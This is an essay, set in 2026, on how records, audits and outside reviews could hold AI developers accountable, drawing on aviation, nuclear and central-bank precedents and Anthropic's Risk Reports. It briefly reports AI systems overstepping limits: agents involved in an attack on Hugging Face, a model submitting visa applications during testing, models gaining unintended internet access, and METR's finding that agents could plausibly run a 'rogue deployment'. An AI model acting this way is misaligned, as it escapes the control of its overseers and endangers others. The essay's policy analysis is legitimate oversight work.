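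In 2008, while facing several legal and regulatory matters, Google told staff that it would make their chats "off the record" by default. Messages between two employees then disappeared after a day unless someone chose to save them. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, Google left hundreds of employees to decide for themselves which chats to preserve. Judge James Donato ruled in 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to keep evidence. The jury was allowed to assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case, and it found against the company.

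In the government's separate case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google went to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". He noted that the company had trained employees to copy lawyers into emails, which could make ordinary business messages look like confidential legal advice. He did not penalize Google for the deleted chats, because a penalty would not have changed his finding that Google had broken the law.

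These cases show that the risk of records being used in court can lead a very rich company to avoid keeping them for about fifteen years, even when they are cheap to keep and its leaders don't care what the public thinks of their judgement. The tactic has limits, since the missing messages themselves became evidence. The cases were about competition law, so they don't show that AI developers delete safety records.

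AI developers now have similar reasons for caution. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. *The New York Times* had seen company emails indicating that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models went unheeded months before the attack. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs will want those emails and any others like them. Outsiders may learn more about who knew what from this lawsuit than they did from the investigation OpenAI invited, but executives at every other developer will also see what happens to people who put warnings in writing. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

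### Reviews that stay out of court

The law can encourage people to write down their mistakes by keeping the record out of court. The best-known protection is attorney–client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. A company can try to extend it to a safety review by having its lawyers commission the work.

Companies can't always keep a report secret by having their lawyers commission it. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to find out what had gone wrong. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, largely because it would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. Lawyers who wanted to keep later reviews secret responded by limiting what investigators wrote down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023),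 by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, draws on more than sixty interviews and finds that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations, and sometimes not to write a report at all. This could make it harder for the company's own security staff to learn from the attack.

Hospitals have firmer protection under a 2005 federal law. A hospital can send an analysis of its errors to a registered patient safety organisation, and an injured patient generally can't obtain that analysis for a lawsuit. This gives doctors more reason to be frank and lets the organisation compare errors from many hospitals. But the patient may never find out what the hospital concluded about the operation that went wrong. Florida's voters had already rejected this kind of secrecy in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical mistakes.

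The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has a better compromise. It publishes its findings, but nobody can use its report on the probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The victims' lawyers can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would mean publishing what a model did, when managers learned of it and what they decided, while keeping the reviewers' opinions about fault out of court. A developer that resisted records because of legal risk should welcome this arrangement, but one that feared for its leaders' reputations would still object because everyone could read the report.

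### Results that only governments see

Lawmakers have mostly kept the more sensitive records secret. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary, which may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but nobody will be able to use it to judge a particular company.

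In June 2026, an executive order set up a more extensive federal arrangement, inviting developers to give national security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until 1 July. In October, a *Lawfare* analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

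Early testing by people with access to classified knowledge could prevent a disaster even if the public never learns the results, and it would be foolish to publish exactly how a model helped someone make a weapon. But keeping the results secret means outsiders can't tell whether the government found that a developer had underestimated its own model. They would most need to know this when the same developer makes its next safety claim.

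Officials can fear blame too, because a published test would count against them as well as the company if they cleared a model that later caused harm. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This makes their independence harder to rely on, and without published results, outsiders can't check whether political pressure has affected the tests. The government could reduce the problem with little risk to security by publishing the name of each model it tests, the date of the test, and whether it agreed with the developer about which thresholds the model had reached.

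In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). A State Department spokesman said the task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Such reports would help the government notice patterns across companies, but they would help outsiders only if the government published them with the companies' names.

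### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

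*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from both and make sure the company acts on them.

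The accord is not law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, and that the accord itself leaves open the possibility of turning them into law later. The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

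The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they would "aim" to hold the board committee's first review of compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

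None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The report goes to directors, as PwC and EY wanted for the detailed figures about their own audits. Directors can act on a bad report and may have the authority to delay a release, so an honest committee could make a company safer. How independent the committee can be depends on who chooses the directors, and at Meta, Zuckerberg chooses them because he controls a majority of the votes.

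The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor either. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warned that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might review controls it helped to design, or agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her objection is sound because the accord lets the developer choose the auditor, the scope and the standard, though Schellman sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from strict rules on who may do it.

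Since the accord commits six competitors at once, competition gives them less reason to refuse it. But the accord exposes so little that signing it is weak evidence of whether they fear exposure. Meta's choices are better evidence. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainties and requirements that it thought went beyond the AI Act. Fourteen months later it signed an American accord with no penalties. That looks like concern about legal risk, although Meta could also have judged the European rules to be worse.

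In January 2027, outsiders will be able to check what companies disclose about their auditors. A company that has hired an auditor could easily name the firm, describe what it will examine and list any other work the firm does for the company, all without revealing a vulnerability. Neither security nor cost will be a convincing excuse for withholding even the firm's name.

### Who should write the standards?

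SB 53 lets companies write the standards they must follow. According to Gallagher, Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who worked in the Trump White House, sees this as arguably a strength. In Ball's view, the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which rules would be best, so people who understand it should lead the way.

Anthropic's experience supports him. The company replaced the tasks in its 2023 self-replication test within about a year, and its quick tests for biological weapons soon stopped giving clear results. If California had written either set of tests into law, developers might still be running useless tests to avoid a fine. A detailed law could also encourage companies to pass the official test and stop looking for dangers that test misses.

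Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but thinks that companies shouldn't write their own either. She also doesn't think auditing is enough. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was designed to be easy to pass. She prefers a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their proposal, the government would decide what results it wanted, such as a low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

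This would keep much of the flexibility that Ball wants, but if developers could choose among the private bodies, they would be tempted to choose the most lenient, much as a company might prefer an undemanding auditor. The government would have to withdraw licences from bodies whose methods failed. It would also have to judge the bodies by frequent events instead of waiting for a catastrophe, for example by tracking how often independent testers got around safeguards that a body had approved.

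The case for outside standards is stronger for a record's form than for its technical content. Lawmakers can require a company to keep every old version of its framework online, mark each change and publish its results beside its own thresholds without having to predict the future of AI. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes but not to keep an archive, so Anthropic could take down earlier versions of its compliance framework.

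A law could also make companies wait before they weaken a promise. With a 60-day delay, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but it would have had to meet the old standard when it released Claude Opus 4 eight days later, or postpone the release. A regulator could grant an emergency exception if keeping a promise turned out to be dangerous. The delay would give lawyers another reason to advise against strict promises, so it would work best if the law also set a few minimum requirements.

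## Which kinds of record have leaders accepted?

A law can force a developer to keep a record, but pilots, nuclear executives and central bankers have all accepted records that they could have refused or fought much harder. To get them to take part, the designers of these records denied outsiders some information they would have liked to have.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

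The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then asked pilots to report their near misses. Many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and sends each pilot a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the violation some other way, the FAA can still record the violation on the pilot's file, but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, had not broken the rule deliberately and had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

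Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA publishes many of them in a searchable database and alerts the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards.

The scheme is good at revealing hazards because it doesn't identify people. The database doesn't name airlines either, so outsiders can't use it to find out which one is safest. NASA also warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report.

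AI companies could use something similar for their employees. An engineer who had accidentally given a group of AI agents access to the internet might report it to a neutral body that could not tell the engineer's employer. But the United States has thousands of aircraft operators and only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing names would often hide little. If someone had described the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without naming OpenAI, most people in the industry would soon have guessed which company it was. The scheme would work better for small mistakes that could have happened at any developer.

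### Ratings that only the industry sees

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities feared that one more accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry. Joseph Rees's study *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this idea. Later in 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant and rates it from 1, the best, to 5.

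INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives every plant's score, by name. An executive with a bad plant had to sit among peers who knew about it and whose own businesses it endangered. Ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

The average American reactor had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and around one in the early 1990s. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also demanding improvements. Rees thought INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator's backing.

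Private pressure can work slowly, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years before the regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president sent the utility's board a scathing letter, and the utility's two top executives soon left. People who lived near the plant had known nothing of INPO's earlier warnings. A campaign group had asked the regulator for INPO's reports in 1984 and went to court to get them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep the reports secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

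Nuclear executives had reasons to accept INPO that AI executives largely lack. Most utilities then had a local monopoly, so they did not lose customers by showing a weakness to another utility. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. They do share some risk, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them.

METR's pilot assessment of early 2026 is the closest AI developers have come to INPO. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company and concluded publicly that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge. If the four chief executives met once a year to see one another's private reports, they would feel some of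 the pressure that Rees described.

### Unnamed forecasts and delayed transcripts

Four times a year, each of the up to 19 officials who set interest rates at the US Federal Reserve writes down where the rate ought to be at the end of the current year and the next few. Since 2012 the Fed has published these forecasts as a chart of dots without names. The public sees them straight away but can't tell whose they are until many years later.

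In December 2021, Federal Reserve officials' median dot for the interest rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9%, and the highest was only a little above 1%. Inflation then rose much more than they had expected, and by the end of 2022 they had raised the rate to between 4.25% and 4.5%. Each dot shows the rate an official thinks would be appropriate if the economy develops as expected, so it isn't a pure prediction. But anyone could see that the whole committee had badly misjudged the year, so leaving names off the dots didn't protect any particular official.

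The chart is less useful when officials disagree, because readers can't follow one person's dots from one meeting to the next. Giving each person a fixed number would solve this. Suppose eight executives at an AI company published their probabilities every quarter as Forecaster 1 to Forecaster 8, and the company revealed the names after three years. Even before the names came out, outsiders could see whether Forecaster 4 was usually right and whether the company kept ignoring their warnings. Colleagues might guess who Forecaster 4 was, but the executives would still be better protected than if they signed their forecasts.

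The Fed also publishes full transcripts of its meetings, with names, about five years later. It began after October 1993, when its chairman, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that staff had been keeping transcripts, which most members of the committee had not known. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used this surprise to study how people behave once they know others will read what they say. They used software to identify the topics each member talked about between 1987 and 2006, and compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones.

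Newer members prepared better once they knew about the transcripts, covering more topics and using more figures when they discussed the economy. But they joined in less when the committee moved on to interest rates, and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. The career-concern models predict both effects. Hansen and colleagues thought the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because newer members' contributions had more influence on what others discussed afterwards. The study covers one committee under one dominant chairman, and it can't show whether the committee made better decisions.

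An AI company could publish the minutes of the meeting that approved each major model, after a delay. Five years would be far too long, given how quickly the technology changes. After one year, most of the technical secrets would be outdated, and most of the people who made the decision would still be in their jobs.

### Judging how people decided

Leaders often object that a record of results will blame them for bad luck, and experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988) support this objection. Participants read about a surgeon who chose to operate knowing the odds. They rated the decision as worse when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both versions. A company can avoid this by judging leaders on whether they made a decision well, with the right evidence and advice, rather than on how it turned out.

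*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research, found that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should also be well informed and care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusions. People who already know the audience's opinion tend to adopt it. People who find out only after a decision that they must explain it mostly look for reasons why they were right.

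In several of the experiments, people judged on results did worse than people judged on their reasoning. Simonson and Staw (1992), for example, found that students who expected others to judge their results put more money into a failing investment than students who expected to explain how they had decided.

Most of this work tested students on short, unfamiliar tasks. Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) got a different result from a longer experiment, in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or a mixture of the two. Those judged on accuracy forecast better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time, probably because they had repeated feedback to learn from. Those judged on reasoning were better at passing on useful knowledge, and those judged on both had some of each advantage.

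AI developers could use results to judge things that happen often, such as safeguards missing their planned dates, and reasoning to judge decisions about rare catastrophes. Reviewing the reasoning can also fail, because a company can follow every step of a procedure built around a useless test. So reviewers need permission to criticise the procedure as well as to check that people followed it.

### What each scheme gives up

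| Scheme | Whom it names | Who sees it, and when | Penalty | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's pilot reports | Nobody | Anyone, after NASA has processed them | Usually none for an honest mistake | Any way to compare pilots or airlines |
| INPO's ratings | Each plant | Nuclear executives and the regulator, soon after an inspection | Pressure from peers and dearer insurance | The rating of their local plant |
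| The Fed's rate projections | Nobody at first | Anyone, on the day | None | Any one official's record |
| The Fed's transcripts | Every speaker | Anyone, after five years | Damage to a reputation | The chance to react while it matters |

Each scheme keeps some of the conditions for a legible record and gives up others. Which ones it can give up depends on what outsiders need the record for. People can learn about a new flying hazard without knowing the pilot's name. But to decide whether to believe an AI company's next safety claim, they need to know which company made the last one, so removing companies' names would defeat the purpose. Removing employees' names would do much less harm.

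Delaying publication is often a better concession than permanent secrecy, because it addresses most commercial worries and still lets the public see the record eventually. But people who expect to have left before the names are published have less to fear, so the record influences their behavior less.

### Anthropic's safety goals

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it introduced two new kinds of record. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company grades its own progress. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the whole list, and the public sees a version with some details removed.

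Anthropic (2026) logs and dates every change to its roadmap goals, even the correction of a mistyped deadline. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) keeps the old wording, so anyone can compare each goal with what happened. By 19 October, five of the February goals were no longer on the roadmap.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April |
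| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted this as done on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October with part of it unfinished |
| Find ways round its own safeguards as well as outside hackers can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

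The goal about finding ways round safeguards came closest to a legible commitment. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons, and in February it promised to build a method at least as good as all those outsiders combined. It then tested an automated system on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases and took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for humans. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test, but Anthropic had named the comparison beforehand and reported the result in numbers.

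Anthropic graded itself more generously on the two security projects. One was to plan and mock up how its staff would work under extreme security, with the first phase due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September, saying it wanted the same people to work on more urgent security improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had largely set aside the physical security controls the project was meant to include. These changes may have been a sensible use of people's time, but an outside grader would probably have marked the goal as partly met.

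The constitution goal is harder to classify. Anthropic had promised to check its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its model to behave, and to test its own safety arguments thoroughly. It ran the check but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had not tested its arguments as extensively as it had intended. Anthropic called the goal "retired", which leaves unclear whether it was met. This matters because the company's plan for models that can automate research consists largely of roadmap goals, including this one, so changing a goal also changes the safeguard.

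The roadmap is still more informative than most of what AI companies publish. Anthropic stated how sure it was about several goals, writing that it had "moderate confidence" in the work on safeguards and was "highly confident" about the report on customers' data. If it replaced those words with percentages and put an executive's name to each goal, the roadmap would be a small forecast log. This would take very little work, so Anthropic's next list of goals will be an easy test of whether its leaders object to being scored.

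Leaders have less to fear from a roadmap than from a pause commitment, because missing a goal is somewhat embarrassing but doesn't hold up a product. Holden Karnofsky wanted roughly this when he argued for ambitious but achievable targets. Competition therefore explains the change from commitments to goals, but learning is a better explanation for why Anthropic keeps such a complete record of its changes.

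### Risk Reports

The other new record is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic must also report changes to the roadmap and any goals it missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

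Anthropic has to get an outside review only if it has concluded that a model can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version also leaves out too much for readers to judge that conclusion. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Williams and Freund complained that outside these narrow conditions the company would be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz similarly objected that Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then decides whether the argument is good.

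Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than its policy seems to require. METR reviewed the part of the first report, from February 2026, on models automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". METR published reviews of both the original text and the version Anthropic was preparing in response, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

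The second report came out on 14 August. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, and revealed that it had a stronger model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Anthropic also admitted that its filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered this gap the most serious thing in the report. It began the month Anthropic first released a model with these protections, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it without the report.

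In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to. He also noted that the Trust had not yet asked for an outside review, and thought it should. He disagreed with much of the reasoning. For instance, Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch badly misbehaving models, but it had earlier missed a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. It found the problem only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

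These admissions are the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic could have left out the eleven-month gap without changing its conclusion about the overall risk, and a leader who feared looking wrong would have done so. But the report attributes the failure to the company rather than to any individual, so it is weaker evidence of how the leaders would react to a record of their own judgement.

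Two outside reviews followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR then had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reasonable people can evidently disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which is a good reason not to let the developer's own answer decide whether the model needs an outside review.

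### A standards body and an auditing institute

Common standards would make outside reviews easier to compare. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the AI industry, but no such body appears to be inspecting developers yet. The White House accord, which Google signed two months later, lets each company choose its own auditor, so it did not create such a body.

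INPO's history suggests that any such body needs inspectors who can see how a company really works, and consequences for companies that score badly. INPO had insurers, a regulator and worried industry executives to impose those consequences. A body that could only give advice would depend on companies that are trying to overtake one another to follow it. The body should also publish each company's rating. INPO achieved a good deal while keeping its ratings secret, but a government regulator could protect the public if private pressure failed. AI developers have no regulator with comparable powers.

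In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works out how auditing should be done and argues for it, but does not audit companies itself. In the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, outsiders test a model with limited access, much as they already do. The highest should be convincing enough for rival governments to rely on in an agreement.

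A scale like this would help with the audits that the accord's six signatories have promised to arrange. If each company had to state the level of its audit, customers could distinguish a brief check of paperwork from months of inspection. A developer that wanted credit for an audit without the scrutiny would prefer not to state the level.

### Would a confidential record protect anyone outside?

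A confidential record can protect the public if someone who reads it has both the power and a reason to act. At Anthropic, the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports. The board can stop a release, and employees can raise concerns, but both have a financial or professional stake in the company. An outside evaluator is more independent, but all it can do is publish its opinion.

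Evaluators' terms have improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. It argued that it can't publish everything, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what the six METR staff publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can make them remove some sensitive findings.

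METR spent October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is believable, since a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain information its rivals would want. METR also listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

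Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and how much they should do so depends on how willing METR is to object. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a company's risk assessment is badly wrong. An honest reviewer objects to 60% of the bad assessments and mistakenly to 10% of the good ones. If this reviewer doesn't object, the chance falls to 16%. If the reviewer fears losing access and withholds three quarters of its objections, the chance falls only to 27% when it doesn't object. The review would then be almost worthless to the public, even though the reviewer had seen everything.

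METR admits it worries that harsh reports might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. But it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which makes its agreement more credible.

Companies can also make a secret record harder to alter undetected. In a few seconds, a developer can run a confidential document through a hash function, standard software that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody, including a thief or a rival, could work out the document from the string, but changing a single word of the document would produce a different string. If Anthropic published the string for each complete Risk Report now and the report itself three years later, anyone could check that the report had not been rewritten in the meantime.
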